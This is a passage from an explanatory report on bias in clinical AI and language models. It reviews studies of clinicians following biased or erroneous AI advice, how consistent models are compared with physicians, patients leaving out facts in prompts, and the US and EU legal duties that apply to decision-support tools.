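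Even when a model is unbiased, care can be unequal if staff correct more of its mistakes for some patients than for others. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and nurses correct 80 of them in one group but only 60 in the other, perhaps because it is harder to question patients who need an interpreter. That leaves 20 mistakes in one group and 40 in the other, although an audit of the model alone would find no difference between the groups. Mistakes can also affect later care through the medical record. If a nurse copies "probably anxiety" from the model's answer into the notes, the next doctor may take it for a colleague's opinion, and it will be part of the next model's prompt.

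### Clinicians who receive biased advice

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested how far clinicians follow a biased system. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If both effects carried over to practice, a model that was biased in more than about one case in five would make clinicians less accurate overall.

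About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Some explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The study did not test language models, whose written reasons may help even less because they can leave out what caused the answer.

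Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

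Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, used GPT-2, a language model that is now very old. They trained it on 2,000 short sentences to recommend police more often for Black or Muslim men. Then 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police.

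Some participants saw a recommendation ("you should call for police help"), while others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence. The table gives odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that participants called the police more readily for the Black or Muslim man, and asterisks mark statistically significant ratios.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black v. white | Clinicians, Muslim v. religion not stated | Public, Black v. white | Public, Muslim v. religion not stated |
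|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allow people to keep their original, unbiased judgement, but the evidence for this is weaker for racial bias among clinicians. The odds ratio for flags is 1.12, with a 95% interval that reaches 1.65, so a flag could have had as much effect as a recommendation. The difference between flags and recommendations is clearer for Muslim men, and clearest in how often people followed the advice. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would call them (2.82), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87).

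Flags also reduce the influence of an unbiased model. Its recommendations multiplied the odds that a clinician would call the police by 2.74, but its flags multiplied them by only 1.57. A hospital that switches from recommendations to flags therefore reduces the benefit of an unbiased model as well as the harm of a biased one.

### Trials with ChatGPT

Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three vignettes.

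Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who got the unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If that average covers all six vignettes, and the errors lowered scores only on the three that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger. The errors weren't aimed at any group of patients, but a model that gives worse advice about women would presumably mislead doctors in the same way.

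Warning physicians that a model's advice may be wrong can improve their diagnostic reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six vignettes. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

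The traffic light would probably not work as well against bias. Researchers had inserted these errors by hand, so other models had no reason to share them. But all nine models that Huang and colleagues tested recommended less treatment when a note contained stigmatising language, and three models with the same bias could easily give one another's output a green light.

A simpler precaution is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion first.

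Digital Health Insights describes a study from July 2026 that suggests doctors can miss an AI system's bias even after seeing how patients fared. The AI wrongly sorted patients into those who were very sensitive to a treatment for an invented disease and those who were not. Doctors still tended to trust the AI when the results contradicted it.

The most reassuring trial also comes closest to testing patient identity. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The actors read the same script, but half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Physicians' scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man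 and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's advice improved care without adding bias, but their trial didn't test how doctors respond to biased advice. Both groups of physicians received identical prepared advice on the first two questions, and the researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions didn't depend on the patient's stated race or gender. The trial therefore shows only that doctors accepted sound advice to a similar extent for either patient, in one case and with 25 doctors per group. The advice also barely changed the existing gap, which was 16 points before and 15 after.

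The trial also shows how an unstable model can confirm a doctor's mistake. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the correct answer to the triage question, which was full-dose aspirin and the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended that stress test too.

### Variation among doctors and among models

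Doctors are also inconsistent, so a model's sensitivity is easier to interpret when researchers test both on the same cases. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT vignettes that had misled 265 Dutch medical residents in five experiments. Some contained a distracting detail, such as a father with a stomach ulcer in a case of stomach cancer. Others described the patient as aggressive or distrustful.

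These additions lowered the residents' accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, GPT-4's by 21 and GPT-3.5's by 9. The gap between the residents and GPT-4 isn't statistically reliable. With difficult patients, for example, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 67% to 50% in one experiment and from 63% to 50% in another. One extra mistake in six cases would produce the first drop, and one extra mistake in eight cases would produce the second.

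In a different test, the residents' accuracy fell by 15 points after they had seen material about a disease that resembled the next patient's, while ChatGPT's didn't change. This comparison used only 12 cases and old models. In the newer retest by Gourabathina and colleagues, described earlier, changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the physicians. Doctors and models are probably sensitive to different things, in which case each could sometimes catch the other's errors.

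A model can also give the same answer almost every time to a question that divides doctors, which isn't entirely welcome. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. They put each dilemma to 25 physicians once and to 12 models ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its answers varied no more when physicians disagreed than when they agreed.

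*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in ratings of preventive care. The median standard deviation was between 0.40 and 0.55 for the models, depending on the scenario, and between 0.77 and 1.39 for physicians. Both groups varied more when the visit was short.

The comparison in the dilemmas isn't quite fair, because it sets 25 people against repeated answers from one model. One physician who answered the same question ten times might be just as consistent, and the models disagreed with one another about as much as doctors do. But a hospital usually employs many doctors and installs one model, so a patient who gets a biased judgement from one doctor may get a better one from the next, while a bias in the model affects everyone whose case goes through it.

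### Patients who write their own prompts

Members of the public often leave out information a model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people. Participants acted out medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care, with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than participants who weren't assigned one.

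*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which summarises these findings, concludes that the ability to seek missing context is a key part of a chatbot's design. It also notes that people acting out a scenario may behave differently from people with a problem of their own.

A man who has used his inhaler four times without relief might type only "asthma playing up tonight, anything I can do?" His message describes a milder case than the one he has, so a calm answer puts him in the same danger as if the model had misread a full account. This isn't prompt sensitivity in the sense used so far, because the facts in the prompt are different, and tests that keep every clinical fact in the prompt can't detect it. If people with less medical knowledge leave out more, even a model that ignores all identity details will serve them worse.

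Omissions can't explain the whole drop, since participants also had to understand the reply and pick the right condition from those it mentioned. Tests with simulated patients suggest that conversation itself lowers accuracy only slightly. When Zuo and colleagues had a simulated patient give a balanced account over several messages, each model's accuracy stayed within six points of its score on the complete written case. Unlike a real patient, the simulated one had access to all the facts.

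Barnhart and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes will do the most harm to people without a regular doctor, because they have nobody to correct the errors. Even an accurate answer can be risky for them. Someone who can't afford a drug might ask what happens if she misses a dose, learn that the immediate risk is low, and start skipping doses. An insured patient could get the same answer and still collect her next prescription. The researchers present this risk as plausible but have not observed it.

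### Evidence from live use

Studies of models in live use have mostly measured whether clinicians accept and edit the models' text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025, though most used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. That offers some protection against bias, but it means the drafts saved little time. If companies improve the drafts until they rarely need editing, clinicians will have less reason to read them closely.

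Reviewers catch written errors more easily than omissions, which require them to notice that something is missing. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difficulty of catching omissions matters for bias because several of the effects in earlier sections were omissions, such as the missing next steps in answers to vaguely worded questions.

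None of these measures can show whether one group of patients ends up worse off. No published study appears to have followed patients whose clinicians used a language model and compared their outcomes by race, sex or insurance. The closest evidence from real use is Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of the cost-prediction program, which wasn't a language model. A hospital could produce better evidence by introducing a model in some departments before others and comparing missed emergencies across patient groups.

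### Legal duties in the United States and Europe

The most direct US duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI and clinical algorithms, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce those tools' risk of discrimination.

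This wording suits a risk calculator with a field for race better than a language model. When a model reads whole notes, any of them may include the patient's race, sex and age, so a cautious hospital would treat every such model as covered by the rule. Insurance status and housing aren't protected characteristics, although a model's response to them can disadvantage a protected group. The rule applies to organisations that provide care, so it generally doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient consults at home.

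In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The rule on decision tools survived, and is not among the struck-down provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it will keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex. But if a model needlessly refers a transgender patient to a psychiatrist, the patient can now expect little help from the rule.

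In a second change, HHS completed a rule in 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice which looks neutral harms one group more than another. Examples are a model that favours patients who arrive by ambulance and a program that predicts costs instead of illness. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the rule may also weaken enforcement against biased decision tools. The change would have less effect on evidence that a model treats otherwise identical Black and white patients differently, because that is a difference in treatment and not only in results.

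Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals, but not patients, can be exempt from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition assumes that the stated basis is the real one, which is doubtful for a language model. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA also said that it would not enforce device requirements against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Adam and colleagues' experiment suggests that people follow such direct recommendations most readily, including biased ones.

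The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Hospitals must assign trained people to that oversight. A hospital that adapts a general chatbot for emergency triage can take on the developer's duties as well.

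Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties on triage systems were to start in August 2026 and those on medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for devices.
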